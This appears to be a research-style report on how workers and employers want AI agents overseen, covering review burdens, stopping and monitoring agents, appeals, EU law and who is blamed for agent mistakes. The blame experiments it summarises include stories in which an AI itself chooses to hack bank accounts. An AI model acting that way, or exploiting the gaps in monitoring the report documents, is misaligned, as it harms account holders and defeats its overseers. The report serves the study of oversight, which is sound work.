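A question about computer faults distinguishes more clearly between wanting to be told and wanting to approve. A quarter of respondents wanted AI to detect faults early and keep them informed while it fixed them, and 15% wanted it to fix faults before they caused trouble and notify them afterwards. Only 11% chose automatic repair or prevention without such communication. Among people who would let AI deal with faults early, about four in five (40 of every 51) wanted to know what it was doing. This supports the suspicion that more people would accept AI decisions made without prior approval, if everyone could see them, than the 24% in Workday's survey who were comfortable with agents working without human knowledge.

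TeamViewer recommends letting employees challenge actions that harm their work, but it does not report how many want this. The best evidence on appeals in the studies described so far comes from hiring, where Wang and colleagues found that job seekers favoured systems that offered human review after a rejection.

Surveys of the general public add little about which form of oversight people want. *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026), by the consultancy EY, reports that 66% of more than 18,000 people in 23 markets considered human oversight essential, but respondents could have meant any of the five forms.

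### Where the 70% figure comes from

An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine says that 70% of employees are comfortable with AI acting autonomously if they can step in when needed. The article names no source for the figure, which comes from TeamViewer's survey. It also includes two other findings from that survey, that 30% cite security as a leading concern and that IT leaders expect 39% of digital workplace services to run autonomously by 2030.

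TeamViewer's report describes people as comfortable with "systems taking action", which its press release changes slightly to "AI acting autonomously". A system that sends an email after a clerk approves it is taking action, but few people would call it autonomous. "Employees" is also loose, because half the respondents were managers and the report uses the word only for the other half. Neither document includes the survey question or the answers that counted as comfortable.

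The two documents also differ on who took part. The report lists ten countries, with respondent counts that add up to 4,600. The release lists nine markets, leaving out Canada, which has 400 respondents in the report. The release's list therefore fits the stated total of 4,200. The difference probably has little effect on the 70%, but it matters to anyone quoting a Canadian result.

The 70% seems at first to contradict the 61% who preferred AI to take no independent action, since at least 31% of respondents (70 + 61 − 100) must have given both answers. If we also count people who wanted to approve actions first, the overlap rises to at least 59% (70 − 11), because only 11% preferred AI to act without their approval. The people in this overlap had all asked for more control than the ability to step in.

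These answers are compatible if one question measured what workers prefer and the other measured what they would tolerate. The clerk may prefer to sign every settlement but still tolerate an agent that settles claims by itself, as long as she can stop it. An employer could cite the 70% as evidence that staff would tolerate such an arrangement, but not that they would choose it.

The 70% figure also doesn't show that being able to step in makes people more comfortable. To test that, the researchers would have had to ask some respondents about systems they could interrupt and others about identical systems they couldn't. Another question in the survey asked about AI handling eight tasks without human input. For seven of them, at least 70% of respondents were moderately, very or completely comfortable, including 78% for faults that would normally require a help-desk ticket. People may therefore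 be just as comfortable with routine IT work that they cannot interrupt, and the 70% figure may reflect the kind of action they imagined more than the promise of control.

### Slight control over an algorithm

An older series of experiments did compare people who had some control with people who had none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to predict students' scores on a standardised mathematics test and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model. The researchers told them that the model's predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles.

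About a third of participants chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. About three-quarters chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. In another study, the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, depending on the group. Around 70% of each group chose the model, compared with just under half of those who could change nothing. People who could make adjustments also predicted more accurately, because more of them relied on the model instead of their own guesses.

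An adjustment of 2 percentiles can hardly correct an error of 17.5. If participants had wanted control only to fix the model's mistakes, the limit should have made a large difference. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily a lot.

The result also suggests that an employer could persuade staff to use an agent by giving them a token power, such as permission to raise or lower a settlement by $10, without any real protection against the agent's errors. The experiments covered a narrow situation. Participants adjusted a number before it counted, in a task where a mistake cost them a small bonus. They were delegating their own work, and nobody was deciding whether to fire them. The clerk may not be satisfied with a $10 adjustment if the auditor will later ask her about $500, and there is even less reason to expect a warehouse worker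 to accept an automated dismissal because he could adjust one of the scores behind it.

### The argument for a human reviewer

A common argument for oversight is that workers object to unsupervised decisions because they fear errors that nobody will catch. On this view, an employer solves the problem by adding a human reviewer, who catches the errors.

Fear of errors is part of the objection. In TeamViewer's survey, 30% were concerned that AI would make the wrong decision without a human in the loop, as many as were concerned about security, and 20% worried that its actions would be hard to correct or undo. But 20% were concerned about losing control over their work, which could trouble even someone who expected the agent to make no mistakes. The reported shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently name several concerns, and some may have worried about both errors and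 losing control.

A reviewer can also help. Suppose an agent settles 1,000 claims and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer who checks every claim and catches 80% of the errors will correct 16 and miss four. She will probably also overrule a few good settlements. If she does so for 1% of the 980 good ones, she introduces about ten new errors. The company then has about 14 bad settlements instead of 20, a reduction of about 30%, much less than the 80% catch rate suggests. To know how much review helps, an employer would have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch and how often they are wrong themselves.

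#### Reviewers defer to the machine

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of how well doctors noticed a chatbot's errors. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received the unaltered advice.

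The 11.6-point difference is an average over all six cases. If the faulty advice affected only the three cases that contained it, scores on those cases fell by about 23 points. The doctors had the training to spot the errors and were free to ignore the chatbot, but this did not fully protect them. The trial was small, and a doctor solving a written case is in a different position from a clerk approving refunds. Still, the result undermines the assumption that qualified people will notice a mistake simply because they have the chance to.

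Employers could try to reduce deference to the agent by asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's. But the reviewer then does much of the work the employer wanted to delegate. Infosecurity Magazine warns against approval as a "routine click-through exercise" and argues that a reviewer needs enough context, suitable authority and a realistic opportunity to stop the action. The recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed lacked some of that authority in practice.

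#### Review is tiring, and it is work

Reviewers may also lose concentration, and a more accurate agent can make this worse. If each settlement takes two minutes to check, the reviewer in the example needs about 33 hours to check 1,000 of them and encounters an error every 100 minutes on average. If the company then buys an agent that makes a tenth as many errors, she encounters one about every 17 hours. She spends nearly all her effort confirming correct decisions and has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too. A similar loss of concentration may partly explain the 93% approval rate for permission requests in Claude Code.

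TeamViewer reports that respondents spent an average of two hours a week checking AI-generated work, or 5% of a 40-hour week. In the same survey, 51% said they did not always know when to trust AI and when to verify it, and 39% said that reviewing or correcting AI increased their workload. BCG's 2026 survey also lists review time and mental strain as burdens.

Many people respond by checking only some AI outputs. In TeamViewer's survey, 56% of respondents often or always verified outputs before relying on them, but 72% did not verify every one. Most of these outputs were presumably summaries and drafts, which the user can still correct later. Users have less opportunity to make such informal checks when an agent acts on its own.

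Workers who want human oversight may not want to do it themselves. The clerk might want a person to approve every settlement but not want to approve 200 a day herself, particularly if she will be blamed for mistakes. Employers could assign review to dedicated staff and give them time for it, or have software do some of the checking. Deloitte describes "guardian agents", which watch, test and restrict other agents. These would avoid the problem of human reviewers getting bored, but would not satisfy workers who want a person involved.

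#### The complaint may be about having a say

If some workers' complaint is that they have no say, even a perfect reviewer would leave them dissatisfied. Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' research valued human review about equally whether the system made few mistakes or many. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' research valued having control that was too slight to fix the model's mistakes. In EY's public survey, 72% of Canadians considered human oversight essential even when AI systems performed accurately, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Canadians say they’re cautious about AI* (2026).

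The Canadian figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents might take "accurately" to mean right most of the time and still want a person to catch the remaining errors. They were also members of the public answering about AI in general. The two experiments are more persuasive because they varied accuracy or control directly.

Whether human review gives workers a say depends on whether they do the reviewing or can speak to the reviewer. When the clerk approves her own agent's settlements, she can catch its errors and also has the say she wanted. But if an AI system ranks clerks for dismissal, a human resources officer could check its calculations, find them correct and approve the list without hearing from anyone on it. To give those clerks a say, the employer would have to let them appeal to somebody who could change the result.

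An appeal also gives the reviewer information that isn't in the file. The timing system may have measured the clerk's speed correctly and still be unfair to her, because nobody recorded the supplier's bankruptcy. More checking of the same data would not reveal this. But appeals miss errors when people don't know about a decision, don't suspect that it is wrong or don't feel safe enough to complain. An agent's mistake in a worker's favour is unlikely to produce an appeal.

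The argument for human review is only partly right. A reviewer with time, information and authority will usually catch some errors, which may be most of what employees want when they delegate their own work to an agent. When the agent makes decisions about workers, a reviewer who never hears from those workers addresses only part of their complaint, even if the reviewer catches every error.

### Oversight scaled to the stakes

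Many consultants and vendors suggest easing the burden of review by concentrating it on the most important decisions. Deloitte cites Amazon's distinction between "one-way doors", decisions that are hard or impossible to reverse, and "two-way doors", decisions that are easy to reverse. TeamViewer proposes that agents make routine, reversible fixes automatically and tell people about them, but wait for approval before any action that affects security, sensitive data or critical operations. For actions between these extremes, it suggests notifying people and giving them the option to review or escalate.

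A simple calculation shows the logic. Let p be the probability that a decision is wrong, c the chance that a reviewer catches the error, L the loss if nobody does, and r the cost of a review. If we ignore the good decisions that reviewers mistakenly overturn, review is worth its cost when

p × c × L > r.

The refund agent has a 2% error rate. If a reviewer paid $30 an hour spends two minutes on each decision and catches 80% of the errors, r is $1 and the condition holds whenever L exceeds $62.50. The company would then ask her to approve a $500 concession but let the agent grant a $25 one by itself. If tiredness halves the share of errors she catches, the threshold doubles to $125. Having her review fewer decisions may then help, because she can give each one more attention.

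Respondents to TeamViewer's survey seem open to this approach, at least for computer repairs. Asked how much human involvement AI should require when resolving IT issues, 40% said a person should be involved when security, data or business operations could be affected, 31% wanted a person involved before any action, and 13% thought a person should step in only if the AI failed. Far more respondents, 89%, preferred AI to do nothing without their own decision when asked the general question about control. That question required the respondent's own involvement, whereas IT staff could provide it in the question about repairs. Still, the comparison suggests that many people stop insisting on approval for everything when they can picture the task and are offered a conditional rule.

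Comfort also fell as tasks became more sensitive. 54% were very or completely comfortable with AI automating simple, repetitive tasks without human input, compared with 41% for updating systems and 32% for handling confidential information. Handling confidential information was the only task for which a sizeable minority, 22%, said they were not at all comfortable. These results fit the idea that stakes affect how much oversight people want, though Wheeler and colleagues found no direct evidence for it. But confidential information may be a special case, because people worry about privacy as well as mistakes.

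An employer judging the stakes of a decision may overlook losses that fall on others. A missed shift might cost a company $100 but leave the worker unable to pay rent. If the employer counts only its own loss in L, it will review too few of the decisions that workers care about. The agent may also misjudge which cases are serious, which Feng and colleagues identified as a difficulty in deciding when an agent should ask for approval.

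Small decisions can also add up to great harm. If an agent wrongly concedes $25 on each of 4,000 claims, the company loses $100,000 even though no single decision reaches the threshold for approval. A scheduling system could give one group of workers slightly worse shifts every week. In such cases, reviewing a random sample afterwards protects better than requiring approval, because the reviewer sees the pattern as well as the individual decisions.

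### What employers say they can do

Employers' own accounts suggest that many could not yet provide this kind of oversight reliably. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (3 December 2026) reports on a survey of 1,754 senior leaders that EY designed with the research firm Oxford Economics. The 1,606 executives and 148 government officials, from 25 countries, responded between 17 July and 19 August. All had at least moderate responsibility for AI, and all their organisations used agents and had annual revenue or budgets of at least $250 million.

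| What leaders reported | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one agent issue or near miss in the past year | 99% |
| Can immediately halt an agent or revoke its access | 65% |
| Capable human judgement covers most or all agents | 62% |
| Live monitoring of most or all agents | 52% |
| Agents may make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| Human judgement applied consistently to every agent | 23% |
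| Monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents | 6% |

EY's 99% figure is the most striking but probably the least informative. EY counted any issue or near miss that required intervention or remediation, including wrong actions that the organisation blocked before they had an effect. If a clerk rejects a bad settlement, for example, that counts as a near miss even though oversight worked. The survey did not measure severity, so the figure could reflect a year of trivial corrections or of serious losses.

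The 65% of organisations that reported being able to halt an agent at once are closer to what workers ask for, but about a third did not report this basic power to step in. *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (International Business Times, 2026), which covers the same research, reports that fewer than half of chief executives believed their organisation could shut down an agent immediately. Chief executives may know less about the controls than the technical executives who also took part, or may be more candid about them.

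Even when an organisation can halt an agent, the employee working beside it may not be able to. A claims clerk, for example, may have to phone the IT department while the agent continues to settle claims. The five-point gap between the 65% of organisations and TeamViewer's 70% of workers therefore doesn't measure unmet demand.

The ability to stop an agent is of limited use if nobody notices the problem, and only 52% of organisations monitored most or all of their agents live. Between 17% and 52% had both this level of monitoring and the power to halt an agent immediately, depending on how far the two groups overlap. The smallest figure in the table is the 6% of organisations, about 105, that reported monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents, which EY calls an "agentic chain of control".

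The few organisations with a chain of control did somewhat better at containing errors. Among organisations that reported an incorrect action by an agent, 77% of those with a chain of control had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. This is a demanding test, because a company that catches 95% of errors, each independently of the others, has only about a 60% chance of catching all of ten (0.95^10). The survey therefore shows that many organisations let at least one error through, but not what proportion of errors got through.

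The better-equipped organisations were also more willing to give up prior approval. Among them, 54% trusted agents to carry out financial transactions without it, compared with 33% of the rest. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. EY notes that these associations do not show cause. Leaders may feel able to drop prior approval because they can detect and reverse mistakes, much as experienced programmers switch on automatic approval and then watch the agent. But employers who drop it would move further from what TeamViewer's respondents preferred, since 89% wanted AI to do nothing without their own decision.

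In EY's survey, 62% of respondents said that capable human judgement covered most or all of their agents, while 23% applied it consistently to every agent. This gap suggests that many organisations have reviewers for most agents but use them unevenly. EY's five criteria for effective oversight are attention, information, capability, authority and accountability, and a tested process for exceptions. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had capability and authority but still missed planted errors, so employers cannot assume that meeting some criteria makes up for failing others.

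Like TeamViewer, EY has an interest in the subject, because it advises companies on AI and how to control it. Its results are based on leaders' own reports, and EY says it did not assess whether their controls worked. The findings are broadly consistent with another survey of employers, which Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*. More than half of the 3,600 decision-makers in that survey said their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to a gap in how their organisations approve and control it.

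### Which forms of oversight the law provides

Workers who want more oversight than their employer offers may have a legal right to some of it, mainly when a system makes decisions about them. The European Union's AI Act classes systems used to hire, promote, dismiss or evaluate workers as high-risk. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and employers to assign competent people to oversee them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system.

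The Act provides for notice and for someone to be able to step in, but that person need not be the affected worker. It does not generally require a human to approve each employment decision. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, which could help them contest the outcome, but no general right to appeal to the employer. The EU's older data protection law goes further for some fully automated decisions with serious effects, letting people ask for human intervention and contest the result.

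The AI Act is in force, but its main duties for high-risk employment systems do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for employment systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The clerk's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, because it decides about a supplier's debt and not about her.

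The EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to a smaller group, people who work through platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. Platforms must tell workers about automated monitoring and decision-making, and regularly evaluate how these systems affect them. A human must make any decision to suspend or end a worker's account, which amounts to prior approval. Workers can appeal certain decisions by asking the platform to review them, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so a courier's rights in practice depend on the rules of the country where he works.

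California's legislation of September 2026 concerns firing by AI alone. A rule against such firings would require a person to approve them beforehand, but it would not cover other decisions or by itself give the worker a hearing. How much it helped her would depend on what a manager had to do for the decision to count as human. If reading the system's recommendation and agreeing with it were enough, the manager could comply while deferring to the software as readily as the doctors deferred to the chatbot.

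## Who is held accountable when an agent is wrong

Suppose a manager approves an automated dismissal without reading it, and the dismissal turns out to be a mistake. The worker will want to know who is responsible. The manager still approved the dismissal, but the manager, the employer and the software's developer may each blame one of the others. They may also mean different things by "responsible".

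### Cause, explanation, blame and liability

Suppose the clerk's refund agent accepts $1,500 from a supplier who owed $2,000. The agent's reply to the supplier caused the $500 loss. The clerk who started the claim, the manager who removed the approval step and the developer who built the agent also caused it, less directly, but saying so does not in itself criticise any of them.

The auditor then asks the clerk to explain the loss because her name is on the supplier's account. She may have to read the activity log before she can answer.

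Blame is the judgement that someone did wrong. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, draws on a model by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues in which blame for an unintended outcome depends on whether a person had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. A clerk, for example, might have had an obligation to read the agent's log every afternoon but no way to recover money the agent had already paid out.

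Legal liability determines who must compensate whom. A court can order a company to pay even if no employee behaved badly, but it cannot collect money from an agent, because the agent owns nothing.

Accountability, as defined earlier, means having to explain a decision and bear its consequences. An employer can separate the two. For example, the clerk might explain the decision while her manager loses a bonus and the company absorbs the $500. Survey questions about accountability rarely make clear which of the two they cover.

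### What employees say about responsibility

Asana, which sells work management software, surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and the United Kingdom in August 2025, according to the trade news site HR Dive. Asana asked them who was responsible when an AI agent made a mistake, and news outlets have published two different sets of answers. The share who said that no one was responsible, or that they didn't know who was, is a third in The AI Economy's *Workers Hesitant to Trust AI Agents with Their Work* and 39% in Computing's *UK workers say AI agents are 'unreliable'*.

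The 39% almost certainly describes only the British respondents. UNLEASH's *Asana* prints it beside a remark by Asana's head of research that 74% of UK workers already use agents. Computing also gives 74%, whereas The AI Economy gives 77%. Since 1,021 of the respondents were British, the other 1,004 must have been American, and their answers can be estimated from the other two sets.

| Who is responsible for an agent's mistake | All respondents | UK | US (calculated) |
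|---|---|---|---|
| The end user | 22% | 20% | 24% |
| The IT team | 20% | 18% | 22% |
| The agent's creator | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| No one, or don't know | 33% | 39% | 27% |
| Not reported | 16% | 14% | 18% |

The two countries had nearly equal numbers of respondents, so each overall figure is about halfway between the British and American ones. The calculation assumes that Asana did not weight the answers, and rounding could shift the first four American figures by about 1.5 points. Even so, British workers seem to have been considerably more likely than Americans to say that no one was responsible or that they didn't know.

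The bottom two rows are ambiguous. The unreported 14% to 18% may have named a manager or the employer, neither of which appears in the published answers. The 39% combines two different replies, "no one" and "don't know". An employee who says no one is responsible may believe that nobody deserves blame for a machine's error, or may be complaining that the company never assigned responsibility. An employee who doesn't know may just be new. Startups Magazine's *UK companies lack accountability on AI errors* includes both replies when describing the 39%, but UNLEASH reports that all of these people believe no one is responsible.

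ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability* says a third of the sample had no idea whom to contact about an AI problem. If that wording is accurate, the question was about finding help, and a worker could be unable to answer it while being quite sure whom to blame. The web version of Asana's *State of AI at Work 2025* (2025) does not print the question, so readers can't use it to check whether workers were asked about help or blame.

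Many of the workers who were unsure who is accountable may work for employers that have not settled the question. Startups Magazine reports that only 12% of organisations in the British results had clear agreements about which tasks people and AI should handle. Even among companies that Asana classed as successfully scaling up AI, only 33% had such agreements, compared with 13% of the rest. Whatever the question's exact wording, only about a fifth of respondents named the end user, so few workers assume that whoever uses an agent is responsible for its mistakes.

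Salesforce, which sells AI agents, commissioned a YouGov survey in September 2025 of 1,515 Australians and 617 New Zealanders in full-time knowledge work, none ranking above middle management. Salesforce's *Three Quarters of ANZ Knowledge Workers Embrace AI Agents* reports that 38% named a lack of accountability for AI mistakes as their top concern, and calls it the most cited worry about using AI autonomously. But the same release gives higher figures for data privacy (46%) and for trust and reliability (40%). The figures may come from separate questions, one about autonomous AI and one about AI agents in general, but the release doesn't confirm this. It is therefore safer to call accountability one of the leading concerns.

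The 38% probably understates the worry among ordinary staff. Among non-managers, 59% had this concern, compared with 29% of managers, so about 70% of the respondents must have been managers (0.70 × 29 + 0.30 × 59 = 38). In a workforce where one person in five is a manager, the same rates would give 53%.

A "lack of accountability" can also worry people for opposite reasons. One worker may fear that nobody will answer to her when an agent gets her pay wrong, while another may fear that her boss will blame her for whatever the agent does if no rule says who is responsible. Salesforce reports that 47% would be more confident with greater transparency and control, such as knowing what an agent did and why. That could reassure both workers, although a clear record would also make it easier to blame the second.

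### Three roles for AI, and what workers answered for

Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 American workers: six doctors, five bank employees and five people whose work an AI system scheduled or otherwise directed. Each had used the system for at least three months. In interviews of about an hour and a half, they demonstrated it at their workplace and discussed its problems and the changes they wanted.

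| Role of the AI | Software | Who decided | What the worker answered for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Diagnostic support and scan analysis | The doctor | The doctor's own decision |
| Arbiter | Loan underwriting | The software | The software's decision, to customers |
| Manager | Scheduling, hiring and resource allocation | The software set the expected choice | Departing from that choice |

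The doctors, whose software only assisted them, mostly wanted help judging when to rely on it. One radiologist wished it would warn him when a scan's quality might limit its ability to find a bleed. Experienced doctors wanted brief signals they could check quickly, while trainees needed fuller reasoning to learn from. A doctor in this position may miss an error, but she still makes the decision.

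In the accountability-authority asymmetry, a worker is held accountable for an outcome that an AI system wholly or partly decided. This was clearest among the bank staff, whose software was an arbiter.

When AI acted as a manager, workers had to justify departing from its output. At a restaurant chain, someone visited to check whether the crew was following the scheduling system. The recruiting director had to explain to his team any disagreement with the software. He could blame the software if he followed a poor recommendation, but only himself if he overruled it and his own choice turned out badly. A cautious person in his position might follow the software even when he thinks it is probably wrong.

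These workers also lost some of their usual ways of settling a disagreement. One crew member wondered why the system always put the same colleague at the bar, and whether speed was the reason. He couldn't see the rule behind the assignments, and he had less contact with the managers he might once have asked. A supply-chain analyst, however, complained that colleagues who ignored the system's output disrupted everyone else's work.

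The study's design limits what we can conclude from the three roles. A second researcher checked part of the coding, with high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but the roles came from the team's interpretation. Each role corresponds almost entirely to one kind of workplace. Bank staff presumably had to explain head office's refusals long before software issued them, so some of their difficulty may come from banking rather than AI. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two.

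The systems were also diagnostic, underwriting, scheduling and similar decision-support software, so applying the findings to newer AI agents is an inference. The inference is reasonable when an agent issues decisions that an employee must pass on, because the employee's position depends on who can change the decision, whatever technology made it. It is weaker for the purchasing clerk, who can give her agent instructions and set limits in advance. She has authority that the bank staff lacked, so it is fairer to hold her accountable for how she used that authority.

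### The loan officer

When the bank refuses a customer, the loan officer in the study may have to explain a decision he did not make. He told Lee and colleagues that part of his job was now to educate clients, but that the system often gave him little more than a "no" or an instruction to "refer with caution".

One customer had referred a friend in a very similar situation, and the system approved one and refused the other. All the officer could say was, "I don't know man, I'm sorry." The refusal may have been correct, since a small difference in their debts might have put the friends on opposite sides of a limit, but the officer couldn't explain it because he didn't know the reason.

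The officer did not meaningfully cause the refusal, since the system would have issued it whoever sat at the desk, but he has to explain it. A banker in the same study said of her customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." The customer may blame him, although under Malle's model he deserves little blame for something he could not prevent. The interviews don't show that the bank disciplined him for refusals or that he was legally liable for them. The asymmetry in this case is that he must explain a decision he cannot change and face the customer's frustration.

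Many jobs involve explaining other people's decisions. An airline employee at the gate answers for a cancellation she didn't order, and few people would consider her job unjust for that reason alone. But she can usually give passengers a reason, such as a storm, and book them on another flight, whereas the loan officer could not give a reason or offer a remedy.

If the system told a bank employee that a customer's debts were $3,000 above the limit, the employee could explain the refusal and suggest what to do before applying again, but still couldn't help a customer whose file was misleading. Two branch managers described people whose bankruptcies followed medical insurance problems or natural disasters, and said the system gave them little opportunity to record such circumstances. To help those customers, the bank would have to let its staff add information to a case and send it to someone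 who could overturn the refusal.

### Must the user answer for the agent?

An employer might argue that the worker using an agent must be accountable for its mistakes, because someone has to be and the agent cannot. Matthew Kropp of BCG accepts both premises. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his view that AI cannot be accountable because it is software that nobody can hire or fire, and that "some human person has to be responsible for that process".

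An agent cannot answer for its mistakes by bearing the consequences. An employer can switch off a refund agent, but the agent has no salary to lose and cannot compensate anyone. It can produce something that looks like an explanation, though, and its log may be more complete than a clerk's memory. A company could therefore let software do part of the explaining, provided that someone checks whether the explanation is true.

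The claim that someone must answer is more convincing for explanation and compensation than for blame. A refused borrower can reasonably expect somebody to look into his case, and someone has to bear the loss from a bad settlement, even if it is only the person who suffered it. But people can be blameless when things go wrong. If the clerk checks 1,000 settlements, 20 of which are wrong, and catches 80% of the errors, she will miss four even though she did the job well. Reprimanding her for those four would be punishing her for not being perfect.

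Even if both claims are true, they show only that some person or organisation must answer for the mistake, which could be the clerk, her manager, her employer or the developer. Kropp's own conclusion is about whoever is responsible for the process, and that person may never use the agent. An employer would need a further reason to single out the user, such as that she was best placed to prevent the mistake. That may be true of a clerk who told her agent to accept any offer above $1,000, but it isn't true of the loan officer.

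#### The responsibility gap

We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that they cannot, even in principle, predict the behaviour of a machine that learns as it operates, and so cannot justly be held responsible for it. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

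Matthias's argument depends on how much a person must be able to predict to be held responsible. Nobody at the clerk's company could have known that the agent would concede $500 to this supplier on this day. But if the agent gets 2% of settlements wrong, and the errors are independent, the company can expect about 20 bad settlements in every 1,000, and the number will nearly always be between 11 and 29. The company can decide in advance whether the savings are worth that loss, and set money aside. Knowing the error rate seems enough to make the company answerable for the losses, even if no employee deserves blame for any particular one.

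The argument is stronger for new kinds of failure, because the company can learn little about them from past error rates. Even then, the company chose to give the agent access to its accounts without knowing what the agent might do.

#### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite error, blaming someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she examined accidents involving automated systems, including the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 Air France crash, and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the system's reputation.

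Matthias and Elish could both be right. If nobody clearly deserves the blame but an angry customer or an auditor wants a name, the nearest employee is the easiest to find, especially if she signed off on the decision. When an employer has the clerk approve 200 settlements a day, her name will be on every one, even though her approval may give the employer little protection against errors.

The loan officer only partly fits Elish's description. He absorbs the customer's frustration, which might otherwise reach the people who chose the system, but there is no sign that the bank blamed him for the system's errors the way the public may blame a pilot. The clerk would be in a moral crumple zone if her employer reprimanded her for a settlement she never saw.

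#### The deployer answers, or several people share

One reply to both worries is that the humans who deploy an agent should be responsible for its errors, as MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* says. The employer usually chooses how much freedom the agent has, keeps most of the savings and can afford a loss that would ruin an employee. Employers are already responsible for many mistakes by their staff, whose behaviour they also cannot fully predict.

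But "the deployer" can mean the company, the manager who approved the purchase or the clerk who switched the agent on. If the company passes the duty down to the clerk, she is again accountable for the agent's mistakes. The employer may also know less than the developer about a hidden fault in the product. A rule that held only the employer accountable would give the developer less reason to fix it.

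Another option is to divide responsibility according to what each party knew and could have changed. The developer would answer for known faults it didn't disclose, the employer for the level of autonomy it chose, and the clerk for the instructions she gave. This is probably fairer, but it lets each of them blame someone else. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separate culpability from several kinds of accountability and from the duty to prevent harm. Different people can hold these responsibilities, so dividing them doesn't have to make everyone vaguely responsible for everything.

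If the refund agent makes a mistake, the company could bear the financial loss, a named manager could explain what happened and correct the agent's limits, and the clerk could answer only for following the agreed checks. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that companies pair each agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work. That person would need the power to change or stop the agent. Otherwise, like the loan officer, they would be held responsible for decisions they couldn't control.

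### How people divide blame in experiments

In experiments, many people blame the AI itself, though it cannot bear the consequences. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American participants recruited online. Participants read about a user and an AI system involved in hacking bank accounts, then rated how much each was to blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, so the scores for one story can add up to more than 100.

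| What happened in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| The AI told a human to hack accounts | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asked for money, and the human chose to hack | 26 | 94 |

In the study of about 160 people in the first three rows, participants blamed the user much less once the AI chose the method. It made little difference whether the AI also chose its own goal. Participants still gave the user a blame score of about 50 for asking an AI to make money, which is high for an innocent request and suggests that autonomy reduces the user's blame without removing it.

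The last two rows come from a study in which the human and the AI swapped roles. Participants gave a human who chose to hack a score of 94, and an AI that made the same choice a score of 74. They judged the human more harshly for the same act, so a dislike of machines alone does not explain the scores. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer than an AI to refuse an instruction.

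Adding a developer to the story changed how participants judged the user but hardly affected how they judged the AI. In one version, the developer had skipped safety tests and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants gave this user significantly lower blame ratings than the user in the original story, even though leaving the AI unsupervised should, if anything, have raised them. An auditor who knows that a vendor neglected its testing might therefore blame the clerk who used the AI less.

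In another study, Carro and Lagnado involved no other person but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user also fell here, from 50 to 28 in the version where the AI chose to hack. Participants seem to have spread responsibility across more parts, although they weren't asked to divide a fixed total. If this happens in offices too, an incident report that lists every component of an agent could make its user look less responsible than a report that calls it "the AI".

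These comparisons are weaker than those within a single study, because the developer, the two components and the swapped roles were each tested in a later study with new participants. The new participants were about 45 years old on average, compared with 38 in the study that supplied the original scores. The stories also concern a serious crime, and a bad refund settlement may produce a different pattern. None of the stories involved an employer or a manager.

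Other research is inconsistent on whether people blame AI more or less than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more across the situations tested. It also describes research on publicised AI failures, in which participants judged the AI's conduct more wrong when the failure involved a moral violation, but not the conduct of the company, programmers or users behind it. People who are angry at an agent may therefore not direct that anger at those who could correct it.

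#### When managers divide the accountability themselves

Wiles and colleagues tested how people assign accountability for mistakes in work they are responsible for. They gave human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Managers in the same field saw the same documents. A random third were told that they had produced the documents with an AI tool, a third that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and a third that a human employee called Alex had. Each manager then divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership, the AI system and anyone else. The analysis covers 813 managers.

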